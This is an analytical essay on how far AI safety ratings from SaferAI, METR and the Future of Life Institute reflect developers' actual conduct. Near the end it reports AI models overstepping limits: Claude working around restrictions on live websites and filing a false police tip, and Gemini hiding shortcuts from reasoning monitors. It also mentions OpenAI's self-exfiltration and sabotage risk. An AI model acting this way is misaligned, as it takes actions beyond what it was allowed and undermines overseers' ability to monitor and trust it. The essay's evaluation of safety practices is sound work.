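The correlation is moderate. Predicting a company's governance score from its identification score would reduce the typical error by only about 12%, compared with guessing the average every time.

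Even that depends on two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the same calculation gives 3.0 / √(377.6 × 714.5), which is 0.01. Among the other ten, a company's score for identifying risks doesn't predict its score for governance. Meta and Google DeepMind do comparatively well on identification and poorly on governance, while G42 and Microsoft do the opposite.

Removing the top scorers from any table tends to weaken its correlations, so the comparison is a little unfair. But removing the two lowest scorers instead, Naver and Cohere, leaves a correlation of 0.35. Anthropic and OpenAI do show good practices occurring together, but this means that the overall score helps mainly by identifying two companies that do relatively well on both, and a customer already knows which company she is dealing with.

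The other pairs are more varied:

| Pair of dimensions | All twelve companies | Without Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and analysis | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Treatment and governance | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Identification and treatment | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Analysis and treatment | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Identification and governance | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Analysis and governance | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Companies that commit to identifying risks carefully nearly always commit to analysing them carefully too, whether or not the top two companies are included. The tasks are closely related, and the same staff probably do both. The same researcher also gave the initial scores for both dimensions, which may explain some of the agreement. But that researcher also scored risk treatment, which has a much weaker relationship with either. Good commitments seem to occur together mostly when they concern closely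 related work.

A developer's resources explain less of its score than one might expect. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA are among the world's most valuable companies, but none scores above the median of 18%. Money may still matter for expensive practices such as testing, but these companies can easily afford to write better frameworks.

Each dimension's correlation with the overall score is inflated because the score includes that dimension. Four unrelated dimensions with the same spread would each have a correlation of 0.5 with their average. In SaferAI's table, governance has a correlation of 0.84 with the overall score. Its correlation with the average of the other three dimensions is 0.64, which falls to 0.27 without Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's grades have the same problem. A published framework directly raises the grade, so some of the link between the two comes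 from how the grade is calculated.

Twelve companies are also too few for precise figures. If they were a random sample from a larger population, the correlation of 0.47 would be compatible with a population correlation anywhere from about -0.14 to 0.82. But these are the companies that chose to publish a framework, so they are not a random sample.

### Two companies with 16%

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) offers a check that doesn't depend on SaferAI's scoring. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, recorded which of nine elements each of the same twelve frameworks contains.

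Some of its results support inferring individual practices from the overall score. The five companies that SaferAI scored at 20% or more have all nine elements, as does Microsoft at 18%. Seven frameworks include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, so that the tests don't underestimate it. These belong to SaferAI's seven highest scorers, so the overall score perfectly separates the companies with this commitment from those without it. The score doesn't help predict some other elements. All twelve frameworks contain some provision for accountability, so a high score doesn't make it any more likely that a company has one. Naver, at 10%, says when or how often it will test its models, while xAI and NVIDIA, at 16%, do not.

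xAI and NVIDIA themselves differ on three of the nine elements. According to METR, xAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and NVIDIA's has neither. NVIDIA's framework has conditions for halting development, which xAI's lacks. A customer who wants a developer to commit to withholding an unsafe model should prefer xAI on this evidence. Someone more worried about what happens inside the company before release should prefer NVIDIA.

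Even a company's score for one dimension, such as governance, can mislead readers about a single commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a July score sheet for five companies, gave Anthropic 48% for governance and xAI 23%. But xAI scored 75% on naming a person responsible for each major risk, while Anthropic scored 25% and OpenAI 10%. Several of the companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures are out of date.

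An element can also be present without having much force. METR counts xAI's thresholds and its conditions for halting deployment as present, but the Future of Life Institute's July report called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" and found no procedure connecting them to deployment decisions.

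## Where ratings and actual conduct come apart

METR could credit xAI with thresholds that have no clear effect on xAI's decisions because METR was reading a document. Most raters, like METR, seldom see a developer at work, so a practice affects the grade in two steps. The developer decides what to tell outsiders about its conduct, and the rater then turns those disclosures into a score.

A careful company that publishes little will get a lower score than its conduct deserves, and a company that publishes good policies but doesn't follow them will get a higher one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's ratings can err in either direction, and that outsiders can't tell which error has occurred without independent audits. They add that their criteria cover practices they believe companies should document publicly. A low score is therefore a fair criticism of a company's framework,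 even if the company does better in private. But that doesn't help the hospital's purchasing manager, who wants to know what the company does.

The Future of Life Institute has a better chance of catching poor follow-through, because it also uses news reports and benchmark results. But it says that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it cannot check what companies tell it. Because companies disclose so little about the security of model weights, the institute looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. But a company could thoroughly measure how well its model breaks into computers and still leave the model's weights easy to steal.

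### How disclosure affects the value of a score

How much a reader can learn from a score depends on how open companies are about a practice, and on how often they get credit for it without having it. Let d be the share of companies with the practice that disclose it, and f the share of companies without it that a rater credits anyway. The likelihood ratios are then:

L(credit) = d / f

L(no credit) = (1 − d) / (1 − f)

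The table below starts from a 50% estimate that a company has some practice and uses invented values for d and f.

| Situation | d | f | Estimate after credit | Estimate after no credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are open and accurate | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| Companies keep the practice quiet | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| Companies often overstate what they do | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |

Secrecy mostly makes low scores less informative. If companies usually keep a practice quiet, a missing credit lowers the estimated chance that a company follows it only from 50% to 42%. Overstatement affects high scores more, because credit then raises the estimate only to 67%.

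Mistakes can also happen after a company has made its disclosures. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same model version that went through the final safety evaluations. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had modified the model further and described all the changes in its documentation. It added in a comment that the changes were very minor and that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. (A model card, like a system card, documents how a developer examined a model.) The company argued that a fuller report on an earlier model satisfied the answer it had chosen. The grading sheet included that answer without the comment, so a reviewer would have had to look up the survey response to learn that the model card left out the changes.

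Another error, in the grading sheet on information sharing, disadvantaged Google DeepMind. The sheet describes the company's safety framework as still being implemented, although the company told the institute that it had fully implemented it. Neither error is likely to have changed a grade, but both affected the evidence reviewers saw on individual practices.

### What silence means

The Future of Life Institute emailed its survey to the nine companies on 20 April 2026. It let them skip questions, asked them to leave out confidential information and told them it would publish the responses in full. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey. This was the first time xAI had not returned it since the index's first edition.

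A company might ignore the survey because its answers would be embarrassing. Its lawyers might also object to publishing answers about safety, or it might have too few staff to answer 35 questions from a nonprofit that has no power over it. Mistral, which thinks the index favours closed models, may have seen little point in taking part. These explanations have very different implications for how careful the company is, but graders see the same missing answers in each case.

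Such blanks count as zeros in the institute's scores for whistleblowing policies, so DeepSeek averaged 0.0 out of 10. Mistral, which says on its website that it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, averaged 0.5. xAI averaged 1.0 because the institute reused answers the company had given for the December edition. Without those answers, xAI would presumably have scored zero for the same policy.

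Z.ai returned the survey but skipped the section on whistleblowing, and averaged 0.0, the same as DeepSeek. The survey let companies skip that section if nothing had changed since the previous year, which makes the omission less suspicious. Without that option, skipping one section would look worse than ignoring the whole survey, because a company that answers everything else has probably looked at the questions it leaves out.

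The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. The absence of such reports is weak evidence of good treatment at a company with no known reporting channel, because a company can't retaliate against employees for concerns they never raise.

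A developer's silence about a safety practice is better evidence that the practice is absent in some cases than in others. Developers have good reason to publicise outside testing, since a respected tester's name reassures customers. A developer that doesn't mention any probably didn't commission any, although this is less certain for a company that publishes little about anything. Silence about weight security is much weaker evidence, because a careful company may not want to tell thieves how it protects its models.

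### The White House commitments

The best evidence on how commitments compare with disclosures comes from eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. The companies' promises included having people attack their models to find flaws, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their models can do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

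*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses public evidence to assess whether companies kept their eight commitments. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. With help from an AI search tool, they searched each company's blog posts, research papers, model documentation and policies published by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

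Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which handle abuse and harmful content. The researchers decided that a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met that standard.

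The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four of the 30 indicators.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so these figures don't show that companies kept about half their promises. Wang and colleagues point out that just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven in private and scored zero on all of them.

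Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. (The figure in the body of the paper is 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with the individual company scores.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are not mainly model developers, so the commitment may not have suited them. Others may have withheld information for security reasons. But each of the three indicators for this commitment was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak its models. The other companies could probably disclose as much without making their models easier to steal.

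Companies did little better on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, with an average of 34% and eight scores of zero. The indicators measured whether a company offered bounties or prizes for finding flaws and whether its existing bounty programme covered AI systems. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the zeros, because a bounty attracts few reports if nobody has heard of it. A zero for bounties is therefore much stronger evidence that the practice is missing than a zero for weight security is.

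The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many companies earned full marks because they made no models that produce either. The eight that did averaged 84%. All 16 companies satisfied the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which they would also tell customers to sell the models.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Members may behave better than other companies, or they may have learned how to document what they do. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it scored only documents.

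The study could also overrate companies, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Yet Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who could consider outside evidence, called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding.

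### Four companies whose conduct differed from expectations

Readers of xAI's 2025 draft safety framework would have expected the company to share evaluation results for its new models. xAI then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and did not publish one until August. Stelling and colleagues cite the release as an example of poor follow-through, but it could not affect xAI's overall score of 16%, which reflects only the text of the framework.

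The draft also included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, which xAI published in August 2025, left those thresholds out. A reader who compared Grok 4 only with the final version would not know that the model had exceeded a limit xAI once proposed.

xAI's score of 16% was low enough to discourage anyone from relying on the company, but the score was low because its promises were weak, not because it had broken them. A customer might respond to weak promises by asking for stronger ones in a contract. If the company has a record of breaking promises, she would also want a way to check that it was keeping them.

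The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy an average of 4.7 out of 10, not far behind OpenAI's 5.4. Meta got full marks for keeping reporters' identities confidential and for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids. The institute based these scores on Meta's public harassment policy and its survey answers, because its main whistleblowing policy is not public. A reader would reasonably have assumed that people at Meta could raise serious concerns without much fear of legal action.

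Meta took Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, to arbitration over her memoir, *Careless People*, for breaking a non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency ruling forbids her to promote the book or criticise the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer says he cannot promote the book either.

One of the detailed scores did contain a warning, and a prospective employee would have learned more from it than from Meta's average. Meta got zero on whether it states that such agreements cannot prevent people from reporting safety concerns. But this was one of 29 features, and full marks for it would have raised the average only from 4.7 to about 5.0.

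The case shows that Meta will use a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee, which is relevant to anyone thinking of going public. It doesn't show that Meta would punish an engineer who reported a dangerous model through its internal channels, because publishing a memoir is a different act. The policy may work well for internal reports. The institute's reviewers took the case into account and gave Meta a D+ for governance. They could consider it because the dispute was public. If the former employee had complied with the agreement, the reviewers would have had only the policy and Meta's own answers.

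The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the variety of its outside testers. For GPT-5.5, these included government institutes in Britain and the United States, as well as Apollo Research. The outside testers finished examining the model before the public could use it, but many teams inside OpenAI already had it for normal use before the testing was done, which a reader would probably not have expected.

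This makes little difference to the hospital's purchasing manager, who will use the model only after its release. It matters more to someone worried about what a model could do inside the company that built it. OpenAI told the institute that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research, if it were inclined to. The company reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 had that inclination or the necessary autonomy. It also said an automated system monitors its standard internal coding agents, the AI programs that write and run code for its staff. These safeguards are real, but OpenAI runs them itself, and outside testers had not finished looking for problems its staff might have missed.

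Reviewers criticised OpenAI for the timing of its outside tests, which the company had volunteered. They could not criticise the timing at Anthropic and Google DeepMind because neither had disclosed it. Meta finished its outside tests earlier but got little recognition for doing so. In its summary of the domain, the institute states that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal deployment, although Meta's answer appears in the grading sheet.

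Anthropic received the highest safety grade, but when a journalist asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, he said he did not know how its model, Claude, had been used. Reports have linked Claude to the strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits, because a human had made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute notes that the US military was still investigating and that the causes and responsibility remained in dispute.

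Anthropic got a B- for current harms, the highest grade in that domain, even though reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". But they also had evidence that the company had ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that it had lost a contract for refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models.

Military use has little effect on the overall grade under this formula. If the indicators within the domain are weighted equally, changing the military-use grade from an A+ to an F would lower the overall score by about 0.08 points, and Anthropic would have had to lose more than 0.36 to drop below a C+. A reader who considers military work decisive will therefore learn more from the evidence on that indicator than from the C+.

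Better disclosure by Anthropic might not have settled the matter. If Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude, the company had nothing to tell a rater. When a customer controls how a model is used, the developer and its raters may both be unable to learn some of the most important facts.

### When companies report their own faults

Two companies disclosed serious problems in October 2026, months after the evidence cutoff for the July grades. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during testing and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

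In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A reader who saw Anthropic's C+ might have assumed that the company's tests could not affect outsiders. The disclosure should make her less confident of that, but more confident that Anthropic reviews what its models do and will publish embarrassing results, though the delay suggests that the review was slow.

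*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October, describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

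The error is therefore a reason to be less confident that Google always applies its training penalties as intended. But Google found it, measured its effect and explained why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anyone comparing Google with a developer that has reported no such error should ask whether that developer would have noticed one.

Comparing a developer that admits a fault with one that says nothing can be misleading. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, eight have had a model act on an outside website without permission. Four of those eight monitor their models well enough to notice, and three of the four publish what they found. The two developers that have had no incident do no such monitoring.

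| | Had an incident | Monitor well enough to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers that published | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Seven developers that said nothing | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The developers that didn't publish look only slightly better on incidents, because most of them had one too, and far worse on monitoring. A customer who avoided the three that published would probably end up with a supplier that had the same problem without knowing it.

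The conclusion would change if such incidents were rare and only the three developers that published had experienced one. Their admissions would then be good evidence that they were less careful than the rest. The reason for the disclosure also matters, because a company that reports a fault just before a journalist does has shown less openness than one that could have kept it secret. Outsiders often can't tell which happened, and the owner of an affected website may find out about the fault without the company's help.

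Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute sometimes reward companies for admitting problems. They credited Alibaba Cloud for openly reporting signs of misalignment in its model, and at least one reviewer thought the company had properly addressed an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. But the index can also count an admitted incident against a company, because one indicator, under current harms, covers the company's record of safety incidents and its response. Another indicator, under information sharing, covers how well the company reports serious incidents.

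If reviewers weighted the indicators equally within each domain, the incident record would contribute up to 0.08 points to the overall score and incident reporting up to 0.07. A company that disclosed a serious failure could lose points on the first indicator, gain about as many on the second and keep the same overall grade, so readers couldn't tell from the grade that the failure had happened or that the company had been honest about it.

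When a company admits a fault, it is best to revise the estimates of its safeguards and its monitoring separately. Anthropic's report is evidence that containment was weak during its tests, and also that the company investigates and discloses what its models do. Among companies that face similar problems, a voluntary and detailed admission should usually raise an outsider's opinion of the company's monitoring more than it lowers her opinion of its safeguards. The admission deserves less credit if the company was slow to notice the fault or has not fixed it.

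Raters also need to consider how companies will react to the scores. Google's penalty reduced the shortcuts that its model discussed openly, but the share it left unmentioned then rose. Companies differ from models in training, but they also have an incentive to hide whatever lowers their scores. If a rater penalised every admitted fault and gave no credit for the admission, a company that wanted a better grade would be safer saying nothing.

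## Whether raters agree with one another and over time

Two raters can give the same company different grades, and one rater can change the company's grade from one edition to the next, even if the company's practices stay the same. A purchasing manager who sees a gap between raters or a drop between editions therefore has to find its cause before treating it as evidence about outside testing or any other practice.

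### Scope, measurement and weight

Researchers have closely studied whether raters agree about companies' environmental and social conduct, because many investors use these ratings. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six rating agencies. The correlation between two agencies' overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, so an investor who switched agencies would often get a different view of the same company.

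"Aggregate Confusion", a paper on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, traces the disagreement between rating agencies to scope, measurement and weight. Agencies differ in scope if one considers a company's lobbying and another ignores it. They differ in measurement if both assess how a company treats its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases. They differ in weight if the treatment of workers counts for more in one agency's total than in another's. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

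Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave in particular categories. An investor who distrusts the overall rating and relies on the category scores instead may find that they reflect the same opinion. Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can check whether its reviewers show this effect, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

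### Meta and Google DeepMind

AI raters disagree most visibly about Meta and Google DeepMind.

| Rater | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | 1.10 (D) | 2.08 (C) |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 1.32 (D+) | 2.01 (C) |

The AI Lab Watch figures come from SaferAI's paper, where Stelling and colleagues quote them. Both raters gave Google DeepMind 20%, but this is a coincidence, since the two percentages measure different things.

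Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to differences in scope. SaferAI scores only the commitments in a company's safety framework, while the other raters also consider safety research and model cards. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling (working out step by step how a model could lead to harm) and more detailed commitments on monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on optional wording, such as a statement that its safety cases (arguments that a model is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary". The researchers conclude that the ratings complement rather than contradict each other.

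Scope is a good explanation of the gap with AI Lab Watch, because a company can publish a great deal of safety research and still write a vague framework. It works less well for the Future of Life Institute, which grades safety frameworks in a separate domain modelled on SaferAI's four dimensions. If scope were the whole explanation, Meta should have scored level with Google DeepMind or slightly ahead in that domain. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind's framework 2.45 and Meta's 1.62.

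Weight could account for the change in order. In SaferAI's scores, Meta leads by 1 percentage point on identifying risks, 6 on analysing them and 3 on governance, while Google DeepMind leads by 7 on treating risks. If *w* is the weight on treatment and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, Meta's overall lead is:

(1 − w) × (1 + 6 + 3) / 3 − 7w

SaferAI weights the dimensions equally, so *w* is 25% and Meta leads Google DeepMind by 0.75 points. The lead disappears once *w* reaches about 32%. At least one reviewer has used weights that would have this effect. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition quoted a reviewer who had emphasised treatment and governance, arguing that good analysis is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. If only those two dimensions counted, with equal weight, Google DeepMind would lead by 19.5% to 17.5%.

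That edition attributed all differences from SaferAI's scoring to the panel's weights, but weights are unlikely to explain a gap as large as December's. Under any weights, SaferAI's scores put Google DeepMind at most 7 points ahead on a 100-point scale, while the institute's gap of 0.83 is about 19% of its scale. The scales are not equivalent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the reviewers also judged the text differently from SaferAI.

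Their reactions to Google DeepMind's 2025 revision of its framework suggest the same thing. The institute's December report commended the company for adding harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks the framework covers. Stelling and colleagues also credited the wide coverage, but they lowered several scores because the new version was less specific. For example, the old version named three internal councils that would review risks, while the new one referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

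The ratings complement each other on most subjects but contradict each other on which company has the better framework. A customer who cares about a specific commitment can use the score for it without deciding which rater is right about the whole company. For example, SaferAI gave both companies 50% for checking that safeguards keep working after release. Meta's clearest advantage is in looking for new kinds of risk. It scored 75% for its plans to add them to its risk models, while ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

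### When agreement is worth less than it seems

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute agree more often than this case suggests. Both scored the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in late 2025, and they put nine of the ten possible pairs of companies in the same order. The correlation between SaferAI's overall scores and the institute's framework scores is 0.79, well above the average of 0.54 among the six agencies. However, those agencies also differed in scope, and five companies are too few for a reliable correlation.

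The raters' agreement is also not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for one of the four indicators on existential safety, adding more recent papers and companies that the list did not cover. With equal weights, material from these two raters contributes to about a fifth of the institute's overall score. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a passage in a company's framework, the company could lose marks from both SaferAI and the institute.

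This affects how much a second rating should add to a reader's confidence. In the hypothetical group of 100 developers, a good grade raised the estimate for outside testing from 40% to 67%. An equally informative grade from a second rater with separate evidence would raise it to 86%, but one that repeated the first rater's finding would leave it at 67%. Real cases fall between these two, and even raters who don't share files mostly read the same company documents.

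The manager may recognise the opposite problem, too little agreement, from her own industry. *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores* (2015), by Austin, Jha and colleagues, compared four American systems, run by U.S. News & World Report, HealthGrades, the Leapfrog Group and Consumer Reports. No hospital was a high performer in all four. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated as high performers, only 10% received that rating from another.

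Much of this came from differences in purpose. U.S. News looked for the best hospitals for the most difficult cases, while Leapfrog focused on whether hospitals avoid harming patients. A hospital could be excellent at rare operations and mediocre at preventing infections, so a patient would need to know which one a "best hospital" label referred to.

AI raters do better on this test, since SaferAI and the institute both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But the two raters can be compared on few companies, because only five of the 16 covered by SaferAI's paper or the July 2026 index appear in both. G42, third in SaferAI's ranking, is not in the index, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework for SaferAI to score.

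### DeepSeek's three scores

DeepSeek's overall score in the Future of Life Institute's index rose from 0.37 in July 2025 to 1.02 in December and fell to 0.47 in July 2026. The domain results make it hard to believe that the company became much safer within five months and then lost most of the improvement.

| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 1.00 | F |
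| Current harms | 0.85 | 1.67 | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 0.55 | F |
| Existential safety | 0 | 0 | F |
| Governance | 1.35 | 1.14 | F |
| Information sharing | 0 | 1.74 | D- |
| Overall | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

(For July 2026, only letters are available. An F is below 0.7 and a D- is below 1.0.)

Both 2025 editions examined the same DeepSeek model, R1, and neither found any tests for dangerous abilities. Yet DeepSeek's score for risk assessment rose from 0 to 1.00. xAI's score in that domain rose only slightly more, from 0 to 1.18, after xAI had published results for Grok 4 on biological, chemical and hacking risks. DeepSeek's score for safety frameworks also rose by 0.55, although it had no framework in either edition. These two domains contributed 0.26 of DeepSeek's overall rise of 0.65.

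Some of the rise is based on DeepSeek's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute reported in December that the company's employees had become more outspoken about extreme risks and that the company had contributed to national safety standards. Both are relevant to information sharing, the domain with the largest gain.

The indicators had changed as well. The July 2025 index included attack tests by Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute, and reviewers noted DeepSeek's particularly high failure rates in these tests. The December edition dropped both sets of results because nobody could repeat the tests on newer models, and replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The reason was sensible, but the change removed evidence that had counted against DeepSeek. The indicator on lobbying and policy also moved from governance to information sharing, which makes scores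 in those two domains harder to compare across editions.

The biggest change was probably in how reviewers judged Chinese companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower these companies' scores, because it rewarded voluntary self-governance, while China relies more on regulation. For the December assessment, the institute gave reviewers an account of Chinese rules in each domain. It also expanded the panel from six members to eight, and one of the new members, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

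A comparison with the other companies supports this explanation. DeepSeek and Z.ai, the two Chinese companies in both 2025 editions, gained an average of 0.58 points, while the other five gained 0.11. The extra gain could reflect new Chinese rules that changed what companies do, such as the 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content. But it could equally come from reviewers learning about rules already in force. In that case, December's score might be fairer than July's without being evidence of a change at DeepSeek.

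The fall in 2026 has no single explanation either. The Future of Life Institute kept the account of Chinese rules, so removing it cannot have caused the fall. DeepSeek had replaced R1 with V4, but the institute again found no mention of biological, chemical or hacking tests. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined. The current harms domain had two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and DeepSeek faced US allegations that it had supported the Chinese military.

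Reviewers also seem to have become stricter about risk assessment. Of the eight companies in both editions, six received a lower letter grade in that domain, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and only Meta received a higher one. If the standard rises as models become more dangerous, which may be reasonable, a company can receive a lower grade even though it tests its models just as carefully as before.

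A score can also stay the same while a company's commitments weaken. Between its draft safety framework of February 2025 and the final version that August, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Stelling and colleagues lowered a number of its scores as a result. But the Future of Life Institute scored xAI's framework 1.5 both before and after the revision, and its December report listed the publication of a formal framework as progress.

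### A weaker pledge and a steady grade

Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 in December 2025 to 2.66 in July 2026, although the company gave up one of its best-known safety commitments in between.

In version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to stop, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed this unilateral commitment. A Future of Life Institute reviewer said the new version replaced it with "consideration" of a pause, dependent on competitors' behaviour.

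The old promise already had an exception. As Stelling and colleagues point out, version 2.2 said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision. Version 3.0 made that exception much more central.

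Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length. It argued mainly that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In mid-2026 it endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped.

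The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does little about models its rivals are building. But if every company makes its safeguards depend on everyone else's, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. The institute's reviewers saw this happening across the industry. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

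The grades for safety frameworks do not show this retreat.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Of the four companies that reviewers criticised for weaker pledges, two received a higher grade for their frameworks and only one a lower grade. Reviewers liked other parts of Anthropic's new policy, including its detailed risk tiers, outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures, and external review of its risk reports. A reviewer could reasonably think these commitments made up for the lost pledge. Changes in the panel may also have helped raise grades.

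The overall score was even less likely to reflect the change. If the domain's four indicators counted equally, a drop of one full letter grade on the indicator that covered pausing would lower a company's overall score by about 0.04. Anthropic's overall score stayed nearly constant even though its letter grade changed in all six domains. Its grades fell for risk assessment and information sharing and rose in the other four domains, and the changes almost cancelled out.

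This does not show that Anthropic's conduct changed in February. A company can weaken a public commitment and remain just as cautious in private, as Stelling and colleagues note about framework revisions in general. But a regulator who had relied on Anthropic to stop on its own could no longer do so, and Anthropic's unchanged C+ did not reflect that.

### Evidence cutoffs

Every rating has an evidence cutoff, the date after which the rater considers no new information. A shared cutoff is fairer to the companies, since otherwise a reviewer might judge the last company on more recent news than the others. It also gives reviewers time to read a fixed set of documents. However, a grade is already out of date when it is published, and becomes more so until the next edition.

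| Edition of the AI Safety Index | Evidence cutoff | Releases it missed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 24 June 2025 | Grok 4 |
| December 2025 | 8 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| July 2026 | 3 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |

The December edition came out less than a month after its cutoff, but by then all of its top four companies had released newer models. The Future of Life Institute stated this on the results page, but someone who saw only the letter grades in a news report probably wouldn't know it.

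A report can also discuss events that its grades leave out. The introduction to the July 2026 edition mentions the interview in which Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. The interview dates from 10 June, a week after reviewers received their grading sheets, so the sheets could not have included it. The introduction also covers the US government's order to suspend Claude Fable 5, which came later that month. Readers could easily assume that Anthropic's C+ accounts for both events. The grade could not reflect the incidents that Anthropic and Google disclosed in October.

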